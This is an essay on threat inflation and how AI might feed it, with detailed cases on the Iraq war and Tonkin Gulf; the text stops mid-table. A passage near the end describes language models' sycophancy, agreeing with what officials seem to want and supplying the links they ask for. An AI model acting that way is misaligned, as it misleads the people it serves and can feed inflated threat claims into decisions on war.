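# AI-generated threat inflation and public support for military escalation

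## What threat inflation is and where AI could add to it

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than a disinterested analysis of the evidence would support. Foreign policy scholars use the term mostly for the arguments governments make before a war or a rise in military spending. When these arguments succeed, they often lead to escalation, which is a move to a more forceful stage of a dispute, such as from sanctions to air strikes or from air strikes to invasion. Artificial intelligence (AI) could add to threat inflation because it can fabricate footage of an attack, argue with voters and draft intelligence reports, all of which used to require skilled people.

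The usual academic definition is slightly narrower. Thrall and Cramer (2009) define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create a level of concern "beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". Their book, *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, collects essays on why American leaders exaggerate dangers and when the public goes along. The definition fits presidents and ministers better than it fits a stranger who posts an invented missile strike to earn advertising money, but AI makes such people harder to leave out of a definition.

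### Four signs of an inflated claim

A claim about a threat can be alarming without being inflated. Evidence about an adversary is usually ambiguous, and an official whose job is to protect people will reasonably lean toward the more pessimistic reading. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004), a study of the American case for invading Iraq, gives four signs that distinguish inflation from this ordinary caution. A hypothetical government that wants to bomb a rocket factory in a neighbouring country can illustrate them.

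The first sign of threat inflation is a claim that goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. Suppose experts agree that the neighbour is three to eight years away from a rocket that could reach the capital. A minister who says it could take as little as three years is being cautious, but one who predicts it by the spring is inflating the threat.

Another sign of threat inflation is a series of worst-case claims on questions that have little to do with each other. The minister says that the rocket is nearly ready, that the neighbour poisoned a reservoir, that it pays a militia and that its president does not fear retaliation. Any one of these claims may be right, but an honest analyst would expect some of the four answers to be less alarming. If each claim had a one-in-four chance of being true, and the four were independent, the chance that all were true would be one in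 256. This calculation doesn't hold when the questions are linked, which is why Kaufmann restricts this sign to issues that are unrelated or only weakly related.

The third is a double standard for evidence. For example, a defector says that a factory makes rockets, and a minister repeats the claim the next morning. But when a second defector from the same factory says that production stopped last year, the minister's office rejects the claim on the grounds that it never relies on a single source.

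The last sign is circular reasoning. Inspectors visit the factory and find no rockets. The minister says the neighbour must have hidden them well, then cites the hiding as evidence that the rockets exist.

Kaufmann treats any one of the four signs as enough, but some are easier to check than others. An editor with no access to secrets can find runs of worst-case claims and circular arguments in a transcript. Detecting a double standard requires seeing the evidence that the speaker set aside. The first sign depends on disinterested experts, who are hard to find. Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that most people who study threats for a living benefit when threats exist, for example through Pentagon research money or the chance of a post in the next administration. Cato favours a restrained foreign policy, so it has its own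 reasons to judge dangers to be small. The best substitute for a disinterested expert is probably agreement between experts whose interests conflict. Friedman mentions the air force correcting the army's exaggerations for fear of losing its own budget.

True statements can also inflate a threat. Friedman gives the example of a skier on the beginners' slopes in New Hampshire whose companion warns of avalanches and tells true stories of people killed by them in the Canadian Rockies. The companion leaves out that an avalanche on this hill is very unlikely. Similarly, "They could hit our cities tonight" may be accurate, but the listener cannot tell from it whether the chance is one in two or one in a million.

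### Honest mistake or deliberate selling

Thrall and Cramer sort explanations for threat inflation into four groups: realism (the pressures of rivalry between states), domestic politics, psychology, and constructivism (the shared ideas by which a society decides what counts as a threat). Someone judging a particular claim mostly has to decide whether the speaker has misread the danger or is trying to win support for a policy.

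Misreading is a credible explanation for threat inflation. Intelligence is patchy, and the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety* cites work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon on "hawkish biases", habits of mind that make people see a threat as worse than an objective observer would. Friedman nonetheless thinks analysts use this explanation too often, partly because it is comfortable. If the problem is error, the remedy is better intelligence, and nobody has to give up a policy or accuse a president of dishonesty. Friedman argues instead that leaders mislead on purpose, because danger wins support for foreign policy.

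*The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a case between the two, in which politicians sincerely believe a threat is enormous and appeal to fear to get something done about it. Rosenberg calls this "threat emphasis" and keeps "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration, but admits that they are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intentions. That is a reason to use the wider definition, at least during a crisis, since it requires evidence only about the claim and not about anyone's state of mind.

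Kaufmann's four signs cannot settle the question of motive, because a frightened and sincere official can argue in circles too. What can settle it is a comparison between the public statements and the papers on the official's desk. Deliberate selling tends to leave traces:

- The government publishes the alarming parts of an assessment and holds back the dissents.
- Officials press analysts to change their conclusions, or go around them to friendlier sources.
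- The decision to use force comes before the assessment that supposedly led to it.
- Speakers repeat a claim after their own experts have told them it is wrong.

With an honest mistake, the private papers are as worried as the speeches, and the speeches change when the papers do.

Two Cold War episodes in *High Anxiety* show what evidence of deliberate threat inflation looks like. In 1948 General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Berlin, sent Washington a cable warning that war could come with "dramatic suddenness". Years later, Clay admitted that superiors had asked for it. Historians rarely get clearer evidence than this, but it came far too late to help anyone judge the warning. The evidence on the "missile gap" is less clear. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union had a lead in missiles. The claim was false, but it could have been an honest error. As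 president, Kennedy learned from classified briefings that the United States was ahead and continued the build-up anyway. This tells against simple misperception, although continuing a policy is not quite the same as repeating a claim. Rosenberg recounts a memo in which Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary from 2001 to 2006, told staff to "keep elevating the threat". Even this is not conclusive, because a person who truly believed in the threat could have written the same words.

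Democracies are supposed to catch both kinds of error. According to the theory scholars call the marketplace of ideas, ordinary voters have a reason to examine the case for a war because they pay for it. Opposition parties, journalists and independent experts test the case in public, weak arguments lose support, and leaders who expect this scrutiny hesitate to make them. Kaufmann and Friedman both doubt that this works well for security policy, largely because the government holds the information. It owns the satellites, chooses which findings to release and speaks with an authority that its critics lack. For most citizens, learning enough to object would take more effort than the objection is likely to be worth.

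Still, threat inflation can fail. Friedman writes that alarmism "rarely works", and Mueller (2018), in *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat in International Politics*, accepts that fear sells but notes that not all attempts to sell it succeed. The famous cases are famous because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often threat inflation works.

### Hindsight, and the opposite error

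The fair test of a claim about a threat is the evidence that existed when it was made, including whatever the speaker could have learned by asking. Later events can mislead. An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent has not blundered if no attack comes, and a claim that turned out true may have been a lucky guess. If a warning prompts defences that deter the attacker, the danger will look imaginary afterwards. Kaufmann's charge about Iraq meets this test because it rests on information that was available inside and outside the government before the war.

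Understating a real threat is also an error, and it can be the deadlier one. *High Anxiety*, which argues at length against exaggeration, acknowledges that Europe underestimated Hitler with grave consequences. In a 2012 debate, Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat. Whether or not Romney's ranking was right, the joke looked worse ten years later, when Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as American officials had accurately warned it would. Rosenberg cites the exchange as an exception because a politician was penalized for seeming to overstate a danger. Officials are usually penalized more for seeming to understate one, which gives them a standing reason to lean toward alarm but doesn't justify dismissing every alarm as a sales pitch.

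### Three routes for AI

The most familiar route is false evidence. Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text made or altered with AI, and a deepfake is synthetic video or audio that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Staged pretexts are much older. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe how SS officers put on Polish uniforms in 1939, seized a radio station and broadcast a message against Germany to justify invading Poland. They also cite the 2017 confrontation between several Gulf states and Qatar, which began after hackers spread fake quotations from Qatar's emir. They expect deepfakes that purport to reveal an enemy's invasion plans, so that striking first looks like self-defence.

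Something close to this may already have happened. *Introduction* (Drollette, 2026) summarises Polina Sinovets's argument that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in the autumn of 2022 to spread a false allegation that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. In her account, Putin wanted to justify in advance the use of a tactical nuclear weapon, and to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while Russian troops withdrew from part of Kherson. Russian officials could have made the same allegation without deepfakes, so it is hard to say how much the technology added.

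AI clearly makes inflated claims easier to produce, which lets more people produce them. Herb Lin writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that the tools turn out text and images in enormous volume and take little expertise to use. Some of the new producers are not promoting any policy. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* notes that platforms including X pay users according to how many people see their posts, and that AI videos of invented attacks drew millions of views in the first two weeks of the 2026 war. Much of the pro-Iranian material exaggerated Iran's strength to weaken American support for the campaign, not to build support for war. But a fake can have effects its maker didn't intend. A minister may see one and cite it in good faith, in which case the public hears a fabricated claim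 from an official who believes it.

A second route is to argue with people one at a time or tailor the message to each of them. Language models can do both. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It can write fluently on almost any subject within seconds and adapt its argument to each reply, but what it writes may be false.

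Researchers test whether such arguments work with survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different information, ask everyone the same questions and compare the average answers. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, chat by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again, while a comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Elite competitive debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

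The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can present, because it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching when it was limited to human typing speed and message length. That ability would suit an advocate who wants to inflate a threat by citing many true examples of the danger without mentioning how unlikely it is. However, the AI's lead on UK policy may not carry over to a war scare.

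AI could also inflate a threat before any politician speaks, by shaping the intelligence that politicians read. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Ellis said they would not do the analysts' thinking for them. A later article in the CIA's own journal, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), is less confident. It says that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that the models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. This could inflate a threat estimate, the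 formal judgment of what an adversary can do and intends to do, without anyone lying or wanting a war.

### From a claim to a decision

An AI-made claim can contribute to the use of force through public opinion only if five things happen in order. Someone must produce the claim, it must reach people, they must believe it, their belief must raise their support for force, and that support must change what a government decides.

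Each link reduces the effect of the one before it. In a hypothetical case, a fake video reaches 10 per cent of adults, a third of them believe it, and belief raises their support for air strikes by 12 points. Average support across the country then rises by 0.4 points, which an ordinary opinion poll would not detect. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about election campaigns, where voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. The chatbots in the study, which ran on models from late 2024 and early 2025, persuaded people about as well as campaign advertisements did once people were in the conversation, but getting large numbers of people into the conversation was harder.

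The later links are less automatic. Someone can believe a fake atrocity video and conclude that it is time to negotiate. The last link can also run backwards, when leaders choose a war first and then look for a threat that will win support for it. Friedman thinks policy usually works this way. An inflated intelligence estimate may reach only a few dozen officials, and if they believe it, they can make the decision before the public hears the claim.

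## Testing a government's case for war: Iraq, 2002–03

The American case for invading Iraq in March 2003 is good practice because much of what the government knew at the time is now public. After driving Saddam Hussein's army out of Kuwait in 1991, the United States and its allies contained him with economic sanctions, no-fly zones and United Nations inspectors. Until 1998 the inspectors searched for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or weapons of mass destruction (WMD). On 11 September 2001 the Islamist group al-Qaeda, led by Osama bin Laden, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. By the late summer of 2002 President George W. Bush's administration was publicly arguing that containment was no longer enough.

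The case for war relied heavily on secret intelligence, which Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, calls "really without precedent". The United States and Britain had mostly gone to war over events that anyone could see, such as the attack on Pearl Harbor or the occupation of Kuwait. In 2003 the public had to take much more on trust. Kaufmann divides what the public heard into four claims.

### That Saddam Hussein could not be deterred

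If Hussein could be deterred from using a nuclear bomb, as other nuclear-armed rulers have been, an invasion would not have been necessary even if Iraq had one. Officials therefore had to argue that he might attack regardless of the consequences. Bush said in September 2002 that Americans might not be certain Hussein had a nuclear weapon until he used one. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that leaving him with such weapons for even a few more months was "not an option".

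Several of these officials had recently thought otherwise. Condoleezza Rice, who became Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that any such weapons would be "unusable" because Iraq would face "national obliteration". Powell said in February 2001 that Iraq could be contained. Freedman quotes a 1996 interview in which Dick Cheney, later Bush's vice-president, called Hussein one of a "long list of irritants" in the region. The September 11 attack revealed nothing new about Hussein, although officials could reasonably have changed their minds after it. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that he was unlikely to launch an unprovoked WMD attack on the United States.

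The fullest argument for the claim came from outside the administration, in Kenneth Pollack's book *The Threatening Storm* (2002). It used seven episodes to portray Hussein as dangerously reckless, and at least ten members of Congress cited Pollack in hearings. Kaufmann disputes all seven. On Kuwait, he points out that American officials had told Hussein they took no side in his border dispute, so he had little reason to expect a war with the United States. In 1991 Washington hinted at nuclear retaliation if Iraq used chemical weapons on American troops, and Iraq didn't use them. Kaufmann is less convincing on the 1980 invasion of Iran, where he mainly argues that other governments misjudged Iran too. Hussein started two ruinous wars in ten years and was not obviously cautious, but the administration needed to show that he would risk annihilation, and it never explained why he would.

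Kaufmann also finds circular reasoning in this claim. Officials cited Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had the weapons, then cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

### That he worked with al-Qaeda

The strongest version of this claim was that Iraq had helped with the September 11 attacks. It rested on a supposed meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, who flew the first plane into the World Trade Center. The story came from one informant, whom Czech intelligence did not consider credible, and evidence placed Atta in Virginia at the time. By April 2002 the FBI and the CIA had been telling officials for months that the story was unfounded, but Cheney still called it "credible" on television that September.

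Powell made a more modest case to the Security Council. He said Iraq was harbouring the militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, that Zarqawi's network had helped set up a poison training centre in a camp run by the Islamist group Ansar al-Islam, and that Baghdad had an agent among Ansar's leaders. But Ansar wanted to overthrow Hussein and operated in a part of northern Iraq that he didn't control. A senior official later admitted that nobody knew whether the agent had influence over the group or was simply informing on it. The government also kept secret that a captured al-Qaeda planner, Abu Zubaydah, had told his questioners that al-Qaeda's leaders had discussed working with Hussein and rejected the idea.

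This case shows a double standard for evidence. In August 2002 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, pressed two FBI agents to admit that they could not prove Atta had *not* gone to Prague, a standard that almost any story would meet.

Officials often suggested a link between Iraq and the September 11 attacks without stating it. In his 2003 State of the Union address, Bush asked Americans to imagine the hijackers "armed by Saddam Hussein". An editor checking only for false statements would find nothing to correct. Bush may well have believed in the link. *Deliberating Preventive War* (Payne, 2005) cites a report that six days after the attacks he told colleagues he thought Iraq was involved but didn't yet have the evidence. Two years later he publicly acknowledged that there was none.

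### That he was close to a nuclear weapon

Kaufmann regards the nuclear claim as the most important of the four, because only a nuclear attack could frighten Americans more than September 11 had. Cheney said that Iraq had "reconstituted" its nuclear programme and would have a weapon "fairly soon". Bush warned in October 2002 that the final proof could come "in the form of a mushroom cloud".

Intelligence estimates were much less urgent. The CIA thought Iraq would need at least four to eight years to produce enough material for a bomb. The British government estimated in its published dossier that Iraq would need five years or more if sanctions ended, and could not build a weapon while they remained effective. Officials answered such estimates by saying that experts had been badly wrong about Iraq before. Bush said inspectors had found that Iraq had been six months from a bomb in 1991. In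 fact, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had found that Iraq was at least 18 months, and probably four to five years, from having enough uranium for one.

The main physical evidence was the high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import. Rice said that they were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed inside a strong tube, so that the slightly heavier atoms move towards the wall. A bomb programme needs many centrifuges working together.

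The tubes themselves pointed elsewhere:

- Iraq's centrifuge designers had given up on that alloy before 1991.
- The tubes had a coating that suited rockets but not centrifuges.
- They matched parts for artillery munitions that Iraq had used for 15 years.
- Iraq had ordered 120,000 of them. The production plant it planned before 1991 was to have 1,000 centrifuges.

The disagreement inside the government largely followed expertise. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories knew most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else, though it accepted on other grounds that Iraq was probably restarting its nuclear work. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed about the tubes. It also declined to say when Iraq might have a bomb, because it saw no convincing evidence of an active programme. Later inquiries found that the CIA, which Kaufmann lists among the doubters,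 was the leading advocate of the centrifuge theory and that most other agencies sided with it.

Congress and the public learned little of this before the vote on the war. In October 2002 the administration published part of the agencies' joint estimate but left out 40 caveats and dissents, which stayed secret until July 2003. Readers could learn from the published version that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the government's best centrifuge experts. More evidence came out before the invasion. The *Washington Post* reported doubts about the tubes in January 2003, and on 7 March the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they were unlikely to be for centrifuges. His inspectors had by then visited 141 sites and found no sign of a revived programme, but Cheney said ElBaradei was "wrong".

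The other piece of evidence was a report that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. It relied at least partly on forged documents, one of which supposedly bore the signature of a minister who had left office 11 years earlier. According to Kaufmann, when a CIA expert told a White House aide that the story was not credible, the aide asked whether the president could attribute it to British intelligence instead. Bush did so in his State of the Union address. Even if Iraq had bought the uranium, it could not have made a bomb without a way to enrich it.

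### That he held chemical and biological weapons

Many well-informed people believed this claim, including some who opposed the war. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s and had obstructed inspectors throughout the 1990s. Freedman notes that people who suspected Iraq of hiding more than it had declared "were rarely proved wrong". An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2008) attributes the decision to invade partly to "widely shared suppositions" of this kind. Chemical and biological plants can also be small enough to hide, so inspectors could not rule them out as they could a uranium plant.

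The administration inflated the threat by presenting uncertain intelligence as certain. Bush stated as fact in September 2002 that Iraq possessed these weapons, while the Pentagon's intelligence agency was reporting that it had "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was making or stockpiling chemical weapons. Ten days into the invasion, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said of the weapons, "we know where they are".

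Officials were also selective about witness testimony. General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in 1995 and told UN officials that Iraq had lied to inspectors. The administration used this account but did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the 1991 war.

In early March 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said that his teams had found no weapons of mass destruction, that Iraq was now cooperating actively, and that disarmament could be completed within months. After the invasion a 1,200-member American team searched the country. Oren and Solomon recount in *Duelfer 5 Years Later ... WMD as a scare tactic* that the team's final report concluded Iraq had no such weapons when the war began. That finding doesn't show that the suspicion was unreasonable in 2002, but on the evidence of the time it was unreasonable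 to express no doubt and to assume the worst about Hussein's weapons, allies and state of mind all at once.

### What Americans believed

Kaufmann gathered the polls of the period:

| Belief | Dates of polls | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Hussein would sooner or later attack the US with WMD | September–December 2002 | 70–90% |
| Hussein had helped the September 11 attackers | August 2002–March 2003 | 45–66% |
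| Iraq already had WMD | February 2002–February 2003 | 55–69% |
| Iraq already had nuclear weapons | September 2002 | 69% |
| Iraq probably had nuclear weapons | January 2003 | 80% |

These answers depended heavily on the options pollsters offered. In a February 2003 poll that offered both choices, only 20 per cent said Iraq was "directly involved" in September 11, while 56 per cent said it merely worked closely with al-Qaeda. No pollster seems to have asked whether Hussein could be deterred. Some of the beliefs were also older than the campaign. In February 2002, most Americans already thought Iraq had WMD, and Freedman cites a 1998 poll in which 70 per cent said that any use of force should aim to overthrow Hussein.

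Support for an invasion stood at 74 per cent in November 2001, fell to about 50 per cent by August 2002 and then climbed to 66 per cent by March 2003. The rise of about 16 points, which coincided with the public campaign, was large but left support below its November 2001 level. Support for invading without the UN or allies rose from 20 per cent in June 2002 to 55 per cent in March 2003. Most of that rise had happened by August 2002, before the campaign was fully under way and while overall support was still falling, so differences between the polls may explain part of it.

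Kaufmann says that the beliefs "translated directly" into support for war. His article's best evidence is that few people favoured invading for other reasons, such as spreading democracy or freeing Iraqis. Steven Kull, Clay Ramsay and Evan Lewis studied the relationship more closely, using polls taken after the invasion that asked about three false beliefs: that searchers had found WMD, that they had found clear evidence linking Iraq to al-Qaeda, and that world opinion had favoured the war. Support for the war was 23 per cent among people who held none of these beliefs and 86 per cent among those who held all three.

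That is a very large gap, but it doesn't show how much of the support the beliefs caused, because people who already backed the war or trusted Bush had reason to believe whatever justified it. By early 2004, approval of Bush's handling of the war had fallen from 71 per cent to between 41 and 46 per cent, even though 57 per cent of Americans still thought that Iraq had possessed WMD before the war. Kaufmann attributes the fall to casualties and continued fighting.

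### Kaufmann's five causes

In theory, the marketplace of ideas should have exposed these claims, because people inside and outside the government had the evidence against them. Kaufmann gives five reasons why it failed.

For a decade the debate had been about whether Iraq could be stopped from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought it could. The administration shifted the debate to whether Iraq might attack America. Kaufmann draws here on the economist Kenneth Arrow and the political scientist William Riker, who showed that a losing side can win by raising a second issue that splits the majority. Suppose 60 voters in 100 favour containment and 40 favour removing Hussein. If 20 of the 60 can be persuaded that the real issue is a direct attack on American cities, and that this calls for war, the hawks gain a majority without anyone changing their mind about whether Iraq's neighbours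 were safe.

The White House also controlled the intelligence, so it could keep the 40 caveats and dissents secret until after the invasion. Rumsfeld set up an Office of Special Plans, which bypassed the regular agencies and sent unverified reports to senior officials. Some of these reports came from Iraqi exiles who hoped to replace Hussein. Anonymous intelligence officials complained dozens of times that Cheney, Rumsfeld and others had pressed analysts to support the White House's position.

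Presidential authority made the claims hard to challenge even when critics had better evidence. In December 2002, 52 per cent of Americans said they would trust the administration over international inspectors, while 36 per cent said they would trust the inspectors. Officials could repeat a discredited claim and still persuade some people, while critics had to answer each point and rarely got to present their own case.

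The press and the opposition did little to correct any of this. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings between July and October 2002, and by Kaufmann's count not one questioned the claims about Hussein's intentions or the nuclear threat. A study of two weeks of television news in early 2003 found that more than half of the 393 quoted sources were US officials and only 4 per cent were Americans who expressed scepticism. Massing, in *Now They Tell Us*, rejects the excuse that analysts with doubts kept quiet until after the invasion. In a letter printed in The New York Review of Books, an expert accused Massing of leaving out work that did not fit the argument. The problem may be wider than Iraq. *Patriot games*, a Duck of Minerva blog post, describes a study which found that reporters question presidents more aggressively when unemployment jumps but tend not to challenge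 them on foreign policy. The researchers suspected that reporters lacked independent information or that patriotism held them back.

Finally, September 11 had frightened people. It made another attack easy to imagine and any promise of safety more attractive. Kaufmann considers the other four causes lasting features of American politics, so the article ends with a warning that the failure could happen again.

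### Rival explanations

Ronald Krebs, in an exchange of letters with Kaufmann titled *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005), thinks that Kaufmann has the emphasis wrong. He argues that September 11 mattered most and the powers of the presidency mattered little. In his account, Americans after the attacks cared more about what was possible than what was probable. Even the administration considered an Iraqi nuclear strike very unlikely, but people could now picture one. Democrats who doubted the case kept quiet because they had no reply that voters would accept, which Krebs calls "rhetorical coercion".

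In *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), a Duck of Minerva post, the political scientist Daniel Nexon finds much of this persuasive but warns that it could become circular. Krebs concludes from the opposition's failure that it could not have succeeded, but better arguments or better organisation might have worked. Nexon adds that some Democrats may simply have been frightened themselves.

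Kaufmann answers that the attacks helped but may not have been necessary. The administration used them to justify war with a country that had nothing to do with them, so a different shock might have served as well. The polls give this some support. Backing for an invasion fell by about 24 points in the nine months after November 2001, when memories of the attacks were freshest, and recovered only once the administration's campaign for war began. Britain's decision to go to war is also hard to explain on Krebs's account, since Britain had not suffered such an attack at home. But Krebs's argument is mostly about the objections politicians could safely raise, which opinion polls don't measure.

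In *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), Jane Kellett Cramer argues that the outcome was due to political culture rather than presidential power or public fear. In this culture, formed during the Cold War, loyal citizens do not question national security policy and Congress defers to the president on war. The decisive moment was the October 2002 vote authorising Bush to use force. Politicians who had voted yes could no longer attack the evidence without condemning their own vote, and those who had voted no had little to gain by continuing to challenge it. This explains why the inspectors' findings changed so little in Washington in early 2003. Yet 23 senators and 133 representatives voted no, so the pressure was far from irresistible.

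Cavanaugh (2007), in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, again emphasizes deception. The paper compares Iraq with early estimates of the Soviet threat and with the escalation in Vietnam, and finds that in each case the administration's public account differed sharply from its private information. The public account also made the chosen policy look likely to succeed and the alternatives look dangerous or impractical. This last point is a useful addition to Kaufmann's four claims, because a government can oversell a war by understating its cost as well as by exaggerating the threat. In the case of Iraq, almost no one challenged the promise of a short, cheap occupation.

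These explanations overlap, and a single war cannot show which of them mattered most.

### How far the intelligence agencies were to blame

Kaufmann writes that the errors "did not result from mistakes by U.S. intelligence agencies". The article came out in the summer of 2004, just as the first official inquiries were contradicting this claim. In July 2004 the Senate intelligence committee found that most of the key judgments in the agencies' October 2002 estimate either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraqi WMD. It found that the claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which Powell had presented to the Security Council, came largely from an informant code-named Curveball,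 who had invented his story. It also faulted the army's weapons analysts for wrongly advising that the aluminium tubes were poorly suited to rockets.

Neither inquiry found that officials had forced analysts to change their conclusions. But the commission said that analysts worked in a climate that discouraged doubt, which may be how politicisation (bending intelligence towards a policy leaders already favour) usually happens.

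The British inquiries also found fault with both the intelligence and the government's use of it. Lord Butler's review of July 2004 found no deliberate distortion, but said the government's dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. He also judged the British claim about African uranium well founded, because it rested on reports besides the forged documents. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty, and that nobody had properly challenged the flawed assessments behind it.

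The Silberman–Robb commission, however, had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence, and the Senate committee put off that question until a second report in 2008. That report found that statements about Iraqi chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had mostly matched what the agencies believed but had left out their disagreements. It also found that the intelligence did not support statements that Iraq had a partnership with al-Qaeda. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected the report.

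The blame therefore differs by claim. Officials went well beyond what their agencies told them about al-Qaeda and deterrence, much as Kaufmann says. The agencies themselves were wrong about chemical and biological weapons, and politicians removed what doubt remained. The agencies were divided on the nuclear programme, and the public heard mainly from the side that turned out to be wrong.

None of this settles whether the administration had decided on war before it looked at the evidence. A leaked British memo of July 2002 records the head of British intelligence reporting from Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Michael Kinsley thought this could be Washington gossip, because the memo did not make clear that it was describing the people who made the decisions. Mark Danner asked who else the head of British intelligence could have meant. Freedman's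 account seems the most plausible. In it, the governments assumed, like almost everyone, that Iraq had the weapons, and examined the intelligence closely only after choosing a policy that depended on it.

### Which causes AI could strengthen

AI could do most to strengthen a government's control of intelligence. Rumsfeld needed a special office and willing staff to assemble a case from raw reports. A language model could now draft one in minutes, and models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user seems to believe or want. An official who asks a model for links between two enemies will probably get some. AI also makes forgery easier. A forger who had checked the Niger documents with a current model would probably have learned that the minister had left office long before.

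AI can also help critics of a government's case. A newsroom can now use it to compare every official statement about a set of tubes with every inspection report in an afternoon. In 2002, though, the most important dissents were classified, and no software would have given reporters access to them.

AI could also help a government change the question by putting the new one to millions of people in the form each finds most worrying. But the Bush administration changed the question with speeches and television interviews, so the gain might be small. A flood of fabricated claims would also leave reporters less time to check the official ones, but Democrats in 2002 were held back by fear of looking weak or unpatriotic rather than by lack of time, and AI does little to change that fear.

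A president's authority depends little on technology. People believed Bush and Powell partly because they assumed both men had seen secret evidence, and an anonymous AI-generated fake has no such advantage unless an official repeats it. AI also could not have produced a shock on the scale of September 11, when al-Qaeda killed thousands of people in front of cameras. But it could be used to spread false reports about who was responsible for a real attack, or to exaggerate a much smaller incident.

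## Checking the incident said to justify force: Tonkin Gulf and Kuwait

George W. Bush's administration built its case for invading Iraq from many claims over many months. Other governments have relied heavily on a single incident, which the public can grasp quickly and critics have little time to check. In August 1964 the United States bombed North Vietnam in response to a naval attack that never happened. In the autumn of 1990 supporters of a war to free Kuwait repeated a teenager's false account of Iraqi soldiers leaving babies to die.

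### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

In 1964 the United States was helping South Vietnam fight a communist insurgency backed by the North. In secret, South Vietnamese commandos raided targets on the North Vietnamese coast under an American plan, while US destroyers patrolled offshore and listened to North Vietnamese radio and radar. Different offices ran the two operations, but North Vietnam had no way of knowing that. On the night of 30 July commandos fired on the island of Hon Me, and the destroyer *Maddox* was soon patrolling the same stretch of coast.

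On the afternoon of 2 August, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*. American listening posts had picked up the preparations, so the crew was ready. The *Maddox* fired first, with three warning shots, and jets from an aircraft carrier helped drive the boats off. One bullet hit the ship and no American was hurt. President Lyndon Johnson sent a protest note and did not retaliate. Intercepted messages showed that naval headquarters in Haiphong had tried to call the boats back, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought a local commander might have acted on impulse.

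Johnson then sent the *Maddox* back with a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*. Robert Hanyok, in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, reconstructed what followed using 122 intelligence reports, most of which earlier historians had never seen. Hanyok was a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. These are the main events of the night of 4–5 August, with Washington times in Eastern Standard Time:

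| Local time | Washington time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18:15 | 06:15 | A listening post at Phu Bai, South Vietnam, warns of a possible operation against the destroyers |
| 21:40 | 09:40 | The destroyers open fire. Phu Bai reports that a boat linked to its warning is about to go under tow |
| 23:35 | 11:35 | The firing ends |
| 00:54 | 12:54 | The patrol's commander reports doubts about the attack |
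| 01:38 | 13:38 | A navy post in the Philippines issues its own translation of the message behind the warning, and reads it as being about refuelling |
| 02:00 | 14:00 | By now Johnson has approved air strikes |
| 02:33 | 14:33 | The NSA issues a translation that seems to confirm the attack |
| 07:00 | 19:00 | The order to strike reaches the Pacific command |
| 10:30 | 22:30 | Navy aircraft take off for North Vietnam |

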